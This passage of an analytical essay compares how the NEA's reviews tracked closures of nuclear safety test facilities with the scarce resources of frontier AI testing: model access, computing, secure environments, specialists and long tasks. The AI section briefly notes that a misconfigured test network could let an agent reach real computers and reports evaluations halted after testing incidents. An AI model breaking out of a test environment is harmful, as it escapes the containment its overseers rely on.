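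Several projects that began after the Fukushima accident were also due to finish in 2025. In September 2024 the NEA and four American organisations held a workshop at Argonne National Laboratory on what research should follow. The NEA's *Summary Report of the FRAME Workshop in Operating and Future Reactors* (2025) stresses the need to sustain key experimental capabilities.

When a facility closes, researchers can sometimes continue part of its work elsewhere. Researchers at ARTIST, in Switzerland, used a scaled-down model to study how much radioactive dust a steam generator would trap after a tube broke. ARTIST has closed, but the NEA's 2021 group noted that researchers could use AEOLUS, a Korean facility, to answer some of the more general questions.

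### How quickly facilities closed

The NEA's 2007 group found that, in the five technical areas it considered unique to the nuclear industry, about 35% of the facilities listed in 2001 had shut. The summary of the 2007 review gives the period as five years, but its introduction gives six. Depending on the period, an average of 7% to 8% of the remaining facilities closed each year.

The group accepted that some closures were appropriate, but it considered the rate high enough for the CSNI to watch the situation closely. The percentage includes both facilities whose work was finished and facilities whose loss left a gap, so it does not measure the damage from closures.

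The same group credited CSNI action with preserving five key facilities between 2000 and 2006 through four joint projects. The facilities were evidently PANDA and PKL (through SETH), LSTF (ROSA), RASPLAV (MASCA) and MACE (MCCI). LSTF had not been on the 2001 list of threatened facilities, but the CSNI arranged a project there later, when the rig was in danger of closing.

The 2007 group named 29 facilities as critical in the long term. By 2021 at least six of them had closed: Halden, PHEBUS, RD-14M, Canada's National Research Universal reactor (NRU), the Japan Materials Testing Reactor (JMTR), and LSCF, a Canadian containment facility. A seventh, the critical assembly PROTEUS, had apparently closed too. Seven closures out of 29 is 24% over fourteen years, or about 2% a year.

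That is a much lower rate than before 2007, but the 2001 group's list included many ordinary facilities. The 2007 group listed only facilities it considered unique and hard to replace, which owners have the most reason to keep open.

The experts also lowered their target. In 2001 they wanted each major reactor type to have thermal-hydraulic facilities in North America, Europe and Asia. The 2007 group said this was no longer practical, given the state of research budgets, and asked the CSNI to ensure at least one facility per reactor type worldwide. The thin coverage of boiling water and heavy-water reactors in 2021 therefore resulted partly from this deliberate reduction. Every major type still had at least one facility, as the lower target required, but these two had only one each.

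### Did the reviews cause the survivals?

The NEA's 2021 group wrote that CSNI action after the first two reviews had kept facilities active "that would otherwise have been lost". Testing this claim requires knowing what the owners would have done without a joint project.

The histories of LSTF and PANDA support the claim. LSTF was in danger when the CSNI started a project there, and by 2007 the experts no longer considered it under immediate threat. SETH kept PANDA busy until 2006, and the 2007 group found the rig in danger again as SETH's funding ran out. SETH-2 and HYMERES then kept it in use until 2021, when the experts again warned that it would need another project. The danger returned each time a project was about to end, so PANDA probably depended on them.

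The 2021 group recorded that Canada and France had developed new facilities to support NEA projects on iodine and other fission products.

The main reason for doubt is the CSNI's rule that a host country must contribute substantially. A country willing to pay half the cost of a project already values the facility, and might have paid for a smaller programme alone. SPES had no willing host and got no project, but this doesn't show that PANDA or PKL would have closed without one, because their hosts were willing from the start. SPES may also have survived in some form, since the 2021 group still counted it among the rigs suited to one type of accident test.

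The twelve facilities that the 2007 group considered in short-term danger allow a rough comparison. Three took part in NEA projects that began in 2007 or 2008. For the other nine, the 2021 group named no NEA project before about 2020.

| NEA project | Open in 2021 | Closed by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Began in 2007 or 2008 | PANDA, MISTRA, PKL | None |
| None named before about 2020 | QUENCH, APEX, PUMA, VULCANO | PHEBUS, CTF, LSVCTF, ARTIST, COMET |

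All three facilities with early projects survived, compared with four of the other nine, or 44%. At that rate, one or two of the three would probably have survived without a project. Chance could also account for the difference. If someone picked three of the twelve facilities at random, the probability that all three would be among the seven survivors is:

**7/12 × 6/11 × 5/10 = 0.16, or about one in six**

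The CSNI supports facilities that have useful experiments to offer and committed owners, and such facilities are more likely to survive even without its support. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether joint projects helped keep facilities open.

It shows even less about the effect of the reviews themselves. PKL got its 2008 project even though the 2007 group had recommended no action there. SETH-2 began in 2007, the year the review was published, so its organisers must have been planning it while the experts were still working on the review. The CSNI may have acted on the group's early advice, or the project might have happened anyway.

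Other funding can be enough to keep a facility open without an early NEA project. In 2007 the experts thought APEX and PUMA might close within one or two years, but both were operating in 2021. The 2021 group wrote that this was "presumably" due to strong industry support, which suggests that it had not checked with the owners. VULCANO survived through national and European Union projects. QUENCH probably relied on German money for most of the period, since the NEA's project there came more than a decade after the warning.

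These cases also cast doubt on whether the facilities labelled as in danger were really likely to close. The experts learn from member countries which facilities are at risk, and a laboratory looking for foreign partners has a reason to say it might close. Even an honest owner may not know whether next year's budget will be approved. If the experts overestimate the danger, the CSNI will appear to have rescued facilities that were never going to close.

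The NEA's groups were also judging work that their own recommendations had prompted. The 2021 group tended to credit the CSNI when a facility with a joint project survived, and usually attributed closures to national decisions. Both explanations may be correct in a particular case, but national decisions also kept PANDA and LSTF open.

The reviews could still have helped where the host paid most of the cost. As the 2001 group had hoped, a laboratory director could use a place in an international programme to show a ministry that foreign experts considered the rig essential and that other countries would share the cost. The host's willingness to pay would then be partly a result of the review, although budget figures alone would not show this.

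The projects probably kept some medium-sized rigs open longer, most likely PANDA and LSTF. The evidence does not support a precise count of facilities saved. The figure of five for 2000–2006 is best read as the number of facilities that the CSNI helped.

### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the owners' records from before each project. If a laboratory had set a closing date, warned its staff and then cancelled the plan when partners joined, the project very likely kept the facility open. If the laboratory had already secured several years of national funding, the project probably paid for extra experiments at a facility that would have stayed open anyway.

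The NEA's 2007 group came close to collecting this information. Its form for each facility included an entry for when the facility would probably close without CSNI action. Someone could now compare those entries with what happened, separately for facilities that received a joint project and those that did not. The forecasts for APEX and PUMA would count as wrong. Future groups could make the test stronger by estimating each facility's probability of closure with and without a joint project, and publishing both estimates before the CSNI decides.

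Detailed accounts would help an evaluator separate the effect of foreign money from that of the host's own commitment, by showing what share of the permanent crew, building and repair costs the partners paid. A facility would have been much more likely to close without the partners if they paid a large part of the wages. But if they covered only the extra cost of each test, the owner could have kept the rig idle without spending more.

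Failed proposals would provide a better comparison than SPES, ideally those where the host was willing to pay but the facility could not recruit enough partners. If most of these facilities closed, foreign participation was probably decisive, but if most continued with a smaller programme, host commitment mattered more.

Gaps between projects are another test, because a facility that depends on partners should be most likely to close during one. PKL survived a gap of almost a year in 2007 and 2008, which suggests that its owner was prepared to wait. The reason for its final closure is less clear. The rig shut when ETHARINUS ended, which is consistent with dependence on the partners' money. But almost two years before the project finished, the NEA (2023) was already citing PKL in slides as an example of a facility that had closed or become unavailable. The owner may have decided to close the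 rig first, and the project may have ended as a result.

Interviews with the ministries and companies that made the decisions would also help, especially if someone outside the NEA conducted them. Officials could say whether they had read the review, whether it changed their minds, and what they would have done if no other country had joined. Their memories might be unreliable after twenty years, so it would be better to ask soon after each decision.

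### Why listing did not save the large test reactors

Four large reactors on the 2007 group's lists had closed by 2021. The group had listed PHEBUS as at short-term risk and the other three, Halden, NRU and JMTR, for long-term monitoring. ASN, the French nuclear safety regulator, counted PHEBUS among eight French experimental reactors in final shutdown at the end of 2023.

Cost was one obstacle. Halden's programme cost about fourteen times as much per year as an average NEA project. The CSNI could not have raised such sums for several reactors at once, and in 2007 the experts rejected a joint project at PHEBUS partly for this reason.

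Halden's case shows that a large joint project with lasting international interest may not be enough to keep a test reactor open either. Its partners had renewed the programme for decades, but the reactor closed in 2018, even though the NEA's support for the wider project was due to continue until 2020.

Age made the problem worse. The NEA's 2007 group reported that Europe's relevant test reactors had been running for 40 to 50 years, and that those in Japan, the United States and Canada were about as old. The main exception was HANARO in Korea, which had operated for about ten years. An old reactor may need a single very large investment to keep running. Partners who commit for three or four years at a time would find this hard to fund, because they might leave long before the refurbished reactor had repaid the investment.

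The final decision also belongs to the host country, which must license the reactor, deal with its waste and eventually dismantle it. The NEA's 2021 group attributed the closures of PHEBUS, Halden and NRU to national decisions. It gave few details of how each government decided, so it is unclear how much cost, age or other considerations mattered in each case.

The reviews also recommended very little action. In 2007 the experts urged the CSNI to pay particular attention to test reactors because they were critical and the most expensive facilities to replace, but recommended no short-term measures for fuel or structural materials. Putting a reactor on the monitoring list did not commit anyone to pay for a refurbishment or even to plan for losing the reactor.

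The losses affected many kinds of research. The 2007 table of critical facilities listed Halden under both fuel and structural materials for all five reactor types. PHEBUS was the only facility listed for integral severe-accident tests, in which researchers follow several stages of an accident in one experiment. The 2021 group named no facility to replace PHEBUS for these tests, although researchers could still study individual stages at other facilities.

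### FIDES and the wait for new reactors

The NEA responded by creating the Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES), which gives member countries access to several test reactors under one arrangement. Countries run separate Joint Experimental Programmes (JEEPs) wherever a suitable reactor is available, rather than relying on a single reactor such as Halden. If one reactor closes, programmes at the others can continue, and new experiments can begin without a completely new organisation.

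FIDES is now in its second phase. It has coordinated nine joint programmes since 2024, according to Research Centre Řež's *Czech contribution to international collaboration on irradiation experiments*. They include studies of fuel that has spent a long time in a reactor, simulated accidents and tests of new structural materials. Experts from fourteen countries and the European Commission met in Idaho in autumn 2025 to review the results. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA meeting focuses on irradiation experiments* (2025) reports that experimenters have irradiated cladding materials and carried out reactivity tests, in which the nuclear reaction in the fuel suddenly speeds up.

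The FIDES framework produces experiments, but it has not fully replaced the Halden reactor. Toyoshi Fuketa, an adviser to Japan's nuclear regulator, told the NEA's January 2023 meetings that FIDES was beneficial and successful but "not enough to fill the big shoes". He wanted many more opportunities for steady irradiation, in which fuel stays at a constant power for a long time, and for ramp testing, in which operators raise the power to see whether the fuel and its cladding can withstand the change.

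Some of the available reactors are unsuitable for long irradiations. TREAT, which the United States has restarted, produces short pulses of power, and researchers use CABRI for similar tests. These reactors can show how fuel responds to a sudden accident, but another reactor must first age the fuel under normal conditions. So even when many reactors are working, there may be too few for one necessary type of test.

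FIDES also depends on national decisions, because it organises access to reactors that others maintain. In 2021 the NEA's experts named Russia's MIR as one of the reactors that could replace some of the lost capability, and its operators were planning a FIDES project. By January 2023 the NEA was citing MIR and PKL as examples of facilities that had closed or become unavailable.

The 2021 group hoped new reactors would close more of the gap. It expected the Jules Horowitz Reactor in France to start by the mid-2020s and MYRRHA in Belgium in the mid-2030s. It also thought the United States could complete its Versatile Test Reactor by 2026. In January 2023, Fuketa said the French and American reactors were still to come and the demand for tests had to be met in the meantime.

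Even if both had kept to the 2021 timetable, seven or eight years would have passed between Halden's closure and their first experiments. Halden's programme mainly served the water-cooled reactors that countries already operate. The American reactor is meant to provide fast neutrons for developing advanced reactors, so it would not be a direct substitute. Plans for new reactors are therefore a poor reason to let an old one close early, unless the new one can do the same tests and already has secure funding.

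### Did the reviews arrive in time?

Each review was published about four years after the CSNI decided to do it, but the dangers it described were often only one to three years away.

| Review | CSNI decision to set up the group | Period of short-term danger | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1997 | About two years from the end of 1999, for the thermal-hydraulic rigs | 2001 |
| 2007 | December 2002 | 2006–2007 | 2007 |
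| 2021 | June 2017 | 2019–2021 in one table, 2021–2024 in the summary | 2021 |

The NEA's 2001 group froze its text in December 1999 because the situation was changing fast. It spent 2000 collecting comments and made only a few updates. By then, FARO's closure had made part of the text out of date. When the group finished its summary, specialists had already met on the behaviour of core debris, but a meeting on molten fuel and water, which the group had recommended, was still under consideration.

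The delay did less harm to the other rigs because the CSNI did not wait for the final report. The group's mandate required it to report to the committee every year, so it could raise urgent cases early. SETH began in April 2001, sixteen months after the group stopped updating the text and within the two years that the experts thought PANDA and PKL had left.

The fourteen-year gap between the last two reviews was a bigger problem. In 2007 Halden and NRU were important but not in immediate danger. Both closed in 2018, before anyone had published a new assessment. The CSNI's working groups followed their own subjects and proposed projects during this time, so the committee had other sources of information. But nobody published an updated list that a ministry could have consulted when deciding whether to refurbish a reactor.

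Parts of the 2021 review were also out of date when it appeared. It must have come out after 12 July 2021, because the experts consulted one of their online sources on that date. Yet they wrote that PKL's owner was expected to propose a new project before the current one ended in 2020. That project, ETHARINUS, had already started in October 2020, so anyone relying on the review would have thought PKL was still looking for its next programme.

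Other entries conflict because the experts updated some passages but not others. They wrote in one place that an NEA project at QUENCH had begun and in another that it was under consideration. They also described ESTER, the project at CHROMIA and VERDON, both as under way and as a proposal in preparation. The difference matters to a possible partner, who could still influence a proposal but would have much less say once the project's budget and tests were settled.

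The 2001 group asked the CSNI for a strategy to keep its recommendations current. A full review every few years is probably too slow for this. The information that changes fastest is simple, such as whether a facility is running, when its funding ends and whether a new project has started. Facility owners could update it every year without senior experts having to reassess every safety issue.

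## When should a facility be allowed to close?

A test facility can reasonably close when it is not needed to answer any open safety question, another rig could take over if a new question arose, and the owner passes on data others can use. This is hard to judge because owners have to decide before anyone knows what the next question will be.

### One facility per reactor type, or several?

The NEA's 2001 group warned countries not to rely on rigs elsewhere, but also proposed studying whether to keep only one major thermal-hydraulic facility per reactor type worldwide. Its summary gives no argument for this reduction, although one would be easy to make.

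If two similar rigs each cost $2 million a year to run, closing one would save $28 million over fourteen years. Part of that could pay for better instruments on the remaining rig. It would probably need them, since the NEA's 2021 group found that many existing facilities lack the instruments to check the most detailed flow calculations. The remaining rig's crew would also have more work. Two rigs that compete for the same partners may each stand idle between projects, and experimenters lose practice when they are not running tests.

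The first argument for having several rigs is that no single rig can supply all the tests that a computer code needs. Later projects supported this argument. From PKL-2 onwards, partners combined the tests at PKL with experiments at PMK in Hungary to represent Russian-designed reactors, at PACTEL in Finland to study the effect of scale, and at ROCOM in Germany to examine three-dimensional mixing in more detail. For a similar reason, a joint project that began in 2014 at Korea's ATLAS rig included two counterpart tests to experiments at LSTF.

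The number of rigs also depends on what counts as a reactor type. The VVER-440 reactors at Paks in Hungary are pressurised water reactors, but *Integral Thermal-Hydraulics Tests for the Safety Evaluation of VVER-440/213 Nuclear Reactors* lists several unusual features, including six cooling loops and horizontal steam generators. These make the plants respond differently when something goes wrong, so Hungarian researchers used their own rig, PMK-2. A planner who treated all pressurised water reactors as one type might have considered PMK-2 unnecessary.

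The 2001 group also wanted to keep expertise in several places, since a large rig and its researchers form what the group called a centre of competence. In reactor physics, existing facilities seemed adequate, but the group similarly warned that more closures would leave too few experts and no independent way to repeat a measurement or review a result.

A second rig is also insurance against a closure. About 24% of the facilities that the experts considered critical in 2007 had closed by 2021. If a reactor type has one rig with that risk, there is a 24% chance that it will have none fourteen years later. With two rigs whose owners decide independently, the chance of losing both is:

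**0.24 × 0.24 = 0.06, or about one in seventeen**

In practice the owners' decisions are linked, because budgets often fall in several countries at once and ministries may rely on each other's rigs. The real risk with two rigs is therefore higher than 6%, though probably lower than with one.

Whether the extra safety is worth $28 million depends on how easily a country could replace a closed rig. The NEA's 2007 group put the replacement cost of the most expensive rigs at more than $10 million without giving an upper limit, so it might be cheaper to close one rig and build another later if needed. But the new rig would take years to build and would start with an inexperienced crew, so keeping the second rig open is more valuable for questions that regulators need answered quickly.

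The two pieces of advice from 2001 are compatible only if countries agree on which rig to keep and its host promises to keep it running. No joint project has produced such a promise, because the agreements last only a few years. The 2007 group wanted the CSNI's long-term strategy to include contingency plans for losing a facility. A useful plan would name the rig that could take over, the changes it would need and who would pay for them.

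### RD-14M, a deliberate closure

Canada's CANDU reactors, which use heavy water, have hundreds of horizontal fuel channels instead of one large pressure vessel, so researchers need a different kind of rig to test how the reactors cool. The RD-14M rig had ten full-length channels with electric heaters, along with pumps and steam generators. It reproduced a real plant's pressure and differences in height, with a total power of 11 megawatts. Staff of the American regulator, the NRC, visited in 1994 and noted that the rig represented all CANDU reactors but was not specific to any one design.

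RD-14M had the highest score of any thermal-hydraulic facility in the 2007 review, yet Canada decommissioned it in 2019. According to the NEA's 2021 review, Canada first consulted its nuclear industry and regulator, who identified no outstanding issue that justified keeping the rig. Researchers had already used it to study a range of accidents, from those that designers plan for to a complete loss of electric power. The high score does not prove the closure was a mistake, because a rig earned some points even for issues that needed no more research.

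Money also mattered. RD-14M stood at Whiteshell Laboratories in Manitoba. According to AECL's *Whiteshell Laboratories*, a government spending review in 1995 cut the company's research funding so much that it could no longer afford to operate the site. Decommissioning began there in 2003, according to the Canadian regulator's page on the site, CNSC's *Nuclear facility*. The rig lasted another sixteen years, which suggests that its users still valued it. But the consultation may also have confirmed a closure that the state of the site had long made likely.

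The 2021 group describes consultation only within Canada. Organisations from Argentina, China, India, South Korea and Romania had also used data from RD-14M, in an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comparison of computer codes. Each of these countries had some interest in whether the rig remained available.

The 2021 review still lists one open issue specific to such reactors: how coolant divides among the horizontal channels as the tubes around the fuel widen with age. The group named other equipment for studying this, including full-scale channel loops and a one-eighth-scale model of the pipework that feeds the channels. Researchers can use this equipment to study parts of the circuit, but not how the whole circuit behaves in an accident. The Korean rig on the group's monitoring list is for studying the moderator, a separate body of heavy water around the channels.

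Closing RD-14M looks reasonable given the questions Canada knew about in 2019. It is harder to defend for all countries with heavy-water reactors, because nobody had confirmed that a replacement was available. India has built a similar rig with less power, but the 2021 group did not know whether it was operating.

### QUENCH and the questions nobody has asked yet

The 2007 group's condition for preserving QUENCH was that someone propose useful new experiments. This was sensible for a facility with a long record of tests, because a unique rig is of little use if its operators can only repeat earlier results.

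Accident-tolerant fuel created a new reason for experiments. Conventional fuel rods are clad in zirconium alloy, which reacts with steam when it is very hot and releases hydrogen and more heat. The water that operators add to cool an overheated core can therefore also feed the reaction. Fuel developers are trying to slow the reaction by coating the cladding with chromium, or to avoid it by replacing the alloy with silicon carbide, a ceramic.

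Researchers can compare the new materials with earlier QUENCH results, but they have to test the materials to find out how long a coating will protect the metal or how a ceramic tube will respond when water suddenly cools it. QUENCH is suitable because each severe test damages the rods, so experimenters need a new bundle anyway and can choose a different cladding. The NEA's joint project there, QUENCH-ATF, is about this kind of fuel.

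The 2007 group could hardly have predicted this use, since interest in accident-tolerant fuel grew mainly after the Fukushima accident four years later. A strict deadline for finding new experiments might have closed the facility too early. But owners could use the same argument to keep any rig open indefinitely, and some rigs would never be needed for new research. The argument is stronger for a rig like QUENCH, which can take new materials without a major rebuild, than for one designed around a single reactor.

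Owners can also put a rig on standby. KROTOS in France stayed on standby until specialists in the SERENA programme recommended new experiments there. Standby costs less than a full programme and gives experts time to define the next research question. But it preserves a capability only if the experimenters have other work nearby and can return.

### What researchers can do with stored data

After a rig closes, data from its past experiments can still be used to test new computer codes. In *ARIANT Assessment against RD-14M Natural Circulation Experiment*, Cui and Waddington tested a code that Canadian Nuclear Laboratories had recently developed. They modelled RD-14M, including its heated channels, pumps and steam generators, and simulated an experiment on natural circulation, in which heat keeps the water moving without pumps. They then compared the calculated pressures, flow rates and temperatures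 with the measurements.

The code predicted most of the important quantities with reasonable accuracy. This is useful evidence that it can simulate natural circulation in CANDU reactors, although the developer's own staff chose the test and judged the result.

International comparisons provide a stronger check because analysts use different codes for the same experiment. The IAEA reports that in an early comparison, participants from six countries used four codes to calculate a large loss of coolant at RD-14M. In a later one, which began in 2007, eight organisations from six countries used four codes to calculate two small leaks from experiments run in 1990 and 1998.

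Regulators can also use stored data to check the industry's calculations. If coolant in a CANDU channel turns to steam, the nuclear reaction can speed up, so analysts need to predict accurately where and when steam forms. Delja and Hawley note in *Computer Codes Validation for Conditions of Core Voiding* that the Canadian industry had used RD-14M to validate its own codes for this purpose. The Canadian regulator has evaluated a different code, TRACE, against an RD-14M test that measured how much of a channel had filled with steam.

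The NEA's 2021 group similarly relied on closed facilities. It suggested using old experiments from LOFT for accidents in which the control rods fail to stop the reaction. It also suggested data from UPTF and two other large rigs for three-dimensional flow in the core, though it noted that these data were only partly available.

Stored data are much less useful for a new fuel or reactor design. A code may match every old test and still be wrong when the cladding is made of a different material or when weak natural forces drive the emergency cooling. Researchers also cannot add a sensor to an old test where a modern three-dimensional calculation needs one, or rerun the test to see whether a faulty valve caused a surprising result.

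Archives also become less useful as independent tests, because a blind prediction requires an experiment whose result the analysts do not already know. Once a rig closes, it can produce no new experiments, so the only ones left for blind prediction are those whose results its owner never released.

### What to keep besides the measurements

To reconstruct an experiment, analysts need not only the recorded temperatures and pressures but also the dimensions of the rig as built, the position of every sensor, and the settings of pumps and valves. They also need to know how much heat escaped through the pipe walls, because a code that leaves out this loss will predict water that is too hot.

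The measurements don't show how the rig was configured, which can change from one test to the next, or what it could not reproduce. RD-14M had a surge tank that absorbed changes in coolant volume, but operators normally closed the valve to it before simulating an accident. An analyst who had only the general drawings might leave the tank connected and calculate the wrong pressure. For some high-temperature tests, the team also reduced the rig to one heated channel in each half of the circuit, to limit the damage if something failed. The power supplies could not reproduce the sudden rise in power that a real reactor would experience.

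Calibration records show how an instrument's signal corresponds to a real temperature or flow, and how uncertain the reading is. Suppose a code predicts 620°C and the sensor reads 600°C. If the sensor is accurate to within 5 degrees, the code is wrong, but if it is accurate only to within 25 degrees, the test cannot show an error. The 2021 group noted that best-estimate calculations often need test data whose own uncertainties are smaller or better understood.

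Wrong values for the pressure losses at bends, valves and changes in pipe width can be especially misleading. According to the NEA's 2021 review, an analyst who enters them may blame the resulting error on something else and change a part of the code that was correct. A good archive therefore includes separate measurements of these losses, ideally from simple tests done before the main experiment.

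For facilities about to close permanently, the 2001 group wanted a complete database of at least the best experiments. It also wanted a record of how the engineers had solved the main problems of simulating an accident, measuring it and operating the rig. This would help a future team build a replacement, whereas the measurements alone would mainly help people who write codes.

Written reports rarely cover everything. Former experimenters may remember that a sensor drifted or that a result looked suspicious at the time. Interviewing the crew before they leave would cost little and could preserve such details. The 2001 group recognised that a data bank needs specialists to maintain it, and was prepared to count the data bank and its specialists together as a centre of excellence.

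Outsiders also need permission to use the data. The IAEA thanked the CANDU Owners Group, an industry association, for releasing the experiment for its first comparison. AECL's *An RD-14M Experiment for the Intercomparison and Validation of Computer Codes* (2000) was written mainly to give participants the information they needed, but AECL still owned the report. The association gave no warranty that the information was accurate or complete. Owners should settle these rights before a rig closes, while the people who can grant permission are still easy to find.

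### The lesson of Halden

The NEA's 2001 group warned that data from large experiments could not be recovered once lost. It recommended that the NEA Data Bank lead an international project to preserve the most important results. The 2007 group agreed that databases mattered but left them out of its review because the NEA was dealing with them separately.

In 2021 the NEA's experts wrote that the availability of data from the large thermal-hydraulic programmes of the 1970s to 1990s had become "difficult or questionable", and that fewer of the people who had led the experiments were still active. They also said that the shutdown of the Halden reactor in 2018 and the project's later activities had highlighted the need to preserve key experiments in international databases. Halden had run for about sixty years, so preserving its archive was a much larger task than saving a dozen tests from a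 small rig. Someone had to decide which experiments mattered most, preferably with help from the staff who had carried them out.

The 2021 group made four recommendations. Every joint project should have a plan for preserving its data and send a copy of the primary data to the NEA. The CSNI's working groups should identify the key datasets in their subjects. A task group drawn from several NEA committees should consider how to store and screen these datasets and what information must accompany the measurements. The working groups should then choose a suitable method for each dataset and start an activity to apply it.

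The first recommendation would make a general rule of what most joint projects already did. The other three cover older experiments, which may no longer have a project, a budget or a responsible manager. These recommendations are harder to carry out, and the group proposed no deadline or source of funding for them.

The closure of PKL is a more practical model. The partners in SYSTHER can presumably study the fifteen tests its owner offered while some of the former crew are still available to answer questions. This gives the partners a reason to find missing documents and correct errors soon after the closure. When the project ends, someone will still have to pay to keep the files readable.

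## Which AI testing resources are scarce?

AI testing depends less than nuclear safety research on large machines that take years to build. Its scarcest resources appear to be specialists, very long test tasks and permission to examine models before release. Computing power is also expensive, but it is less clear that a shortage of it limits government testers.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Before a developer releases one, the developer and governments may want to know whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical weapon. Testers check this by giving the model tasks that resemble parts of such work. They need access to the model, computers to run it on, a secure test environment, specialists who can judge the results, and hard tasks for which they know how well people perform.

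The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the UK government that tests leading models. Its American counterpart, called "the US centre" here, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026.

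### Access to the model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can test it. If a model is closed, the developer decides who can test it, how early, and whether testers can switch off its safeguards. Switching them off matters to testers because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.

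According to the AI Security Institute's overview of its work, it can test leading models before release, and its relations with developers give it some insight into how they build them. American agencies have had less consistent access. According to IFP, a think tank that wants a larger budget for the US centre, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still could not use Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after Anthropic released it.

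Independent testing firms are in a weaker position than AISI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted such firms' work, but that the companies can limit the firms' access or stop using them.

Access to a model differs from access to a test rig because one tester's use barely reduces what is left for others. The developer has to provide some computing and staff time, but it limits access mainly because of concerns about secrecy, security and competition. Governments can therefore ease the shortage of access by law. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model. The AI Office still needs people who can use that access well.

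### Computing power

Testers need a lot of computing power because they learn little from a single run. They try different tools and instructions to find a model's best performance, and repeat runs that may have failed by chance. They also test agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own and may work for hours.

AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, including the AI Research Resource, a group of British supercomputers. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government would expand this resource twentyfold by 2030 as part of an investment of up to £2 billion.

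These sums are for supercomputers that AISI shares with others. Start-ups backed by a government fund also use one of them, Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. AISI's overview does not give the number of computing hours its testers can use, which would be a better measure of their capacity.

IFP treats computing as a fairly small cost. It estimates that the US centre needs $84 million a year to carry out the work the government has assigned to it on preparing for advanced AI. IFP starts with the cost of staff and overheads, then adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The computing budget is therefore:

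**8% × ($84 million ÷ 1.18) = about $5.7 million a year**

That is 7% of the total. IFP sets computing costs at a fixed share of other costs, so its figure would be too low if testers had to run many agents for days at a time.

Testers who use a closed model through the developer's interface also depend on the developer's computing, for which they usually have to pay. Companies sometimes cover this charge with credits. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the UK government is putting £100 million into a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory's purpose is not to test those models, but an evaluator who relied on similar credits would need the company under test to remain willing to provide them.

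### Secure test environments

A secure test environment has to contain the model as well as block outside access. Testers usually build an artificial network to find out whether an agent can break into one, and a mistake in the settings could let the agent reach real computers. Testing a model on questions about chemical and biological weapons can also produce answers that testers must not leak.

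Some testing resources are easy to copy, such as Inspect, a software tool for running evaluations that AISI publishes so that other researchers can use it and add to it. Secure facilities and classified information are much harder to share. IFP expects the US centre to use existing government test environments, and to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the departments of Energy or Homeland Security.

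The evidence that secure environments are scarce is indirect, because neither AISI's overview nor IFP's estimate includes a count of them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations after incidents during testing. CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that incidents at two developers involved the same testing contractor.

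If several developers use one contractor, a fault in its methods can interrupt all their tests at once. But they may have chosen the same firm because it was good or cheap rather than because it was the only one available. A developer can also correct a faulty test environment far sooner than a country can replace a rig like PKL. People who can tell whether an environment is safe enough to use may remain scarce for longer.

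### Specialists and the money to pay them

The shortage of specialists is easier to document, at least in the United States. The table compares the two government bodies.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About £66 million | $10 million from Congress; about $15 million in 2026 including a loan |
| Possible increase | Extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | Government request for $27 million in 2027 |
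| Technical staff | More than 100 | No figure in IFP's estimate |
| Access to closed models | Before release | By agreement with developers |

The British government did not say over how many years it would spend the extra £120 million. The American $10 million is a maximum, as Federal Budget IQ quotes the 2026 budget agreement as setting aside "up to" that amount for the centre, out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives asked for full funding of this work in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

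IFP estimates that a technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads such as benefits and office space. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The $84 million budget would cover about 185 staff after subtracting IFP's allowance for other costs. IFP also describes a minimal version of the centre that would cost $26 million a year and could run only basic evaluations.

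IFP uses these estimates to argue for more money, and based them partly on conversations with evaluation organisations, which might benefit. But others have reached similar conclusions. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told him at a hearing in January 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Britain already spends about as much as IFP recommends for the United States, since the American allocation is about one-eighth of the British budget, according to AP.

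A larger budget would not solve the whole problem. AP reported in November 2026 that the US centre had lost staff and had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Specialists with offers from AI companies may be reluctant to join such an unstable organisation, even if it could pay more.

AISI is in a better position. Its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (AI Security Institute, 2026) calls it the world's largest and best-funded team in its field. But its more than 100 technical staff work on subjects ranging from cyberattacks to AI's influence on people's opinions. A country could have plenty of good programmers and still have to wait for a chemist with security clearance, and the staff total does not show how many have clearance or how many could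 assess a chemical weapons test.

Tests of agents also take more of each specialist's time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. Testers who want to know whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way have to examine every step. According to IFP, evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by trying every possibility, or failed because the question was flawed.

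### Long tasks and secret questions

To judge what a model can do, testers need tasks that are hard enough and unfamiliar enough. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. The Decoder (May 2026) reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Those few tasks now matter most for testing the leading models, given how capable they have become.

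Five tasks cannot support a precise estimate. Suppose a model could complete half of all tasks of this length. If testers chose five at random and ran each once, the probability that it would complete at least four or at most one is:

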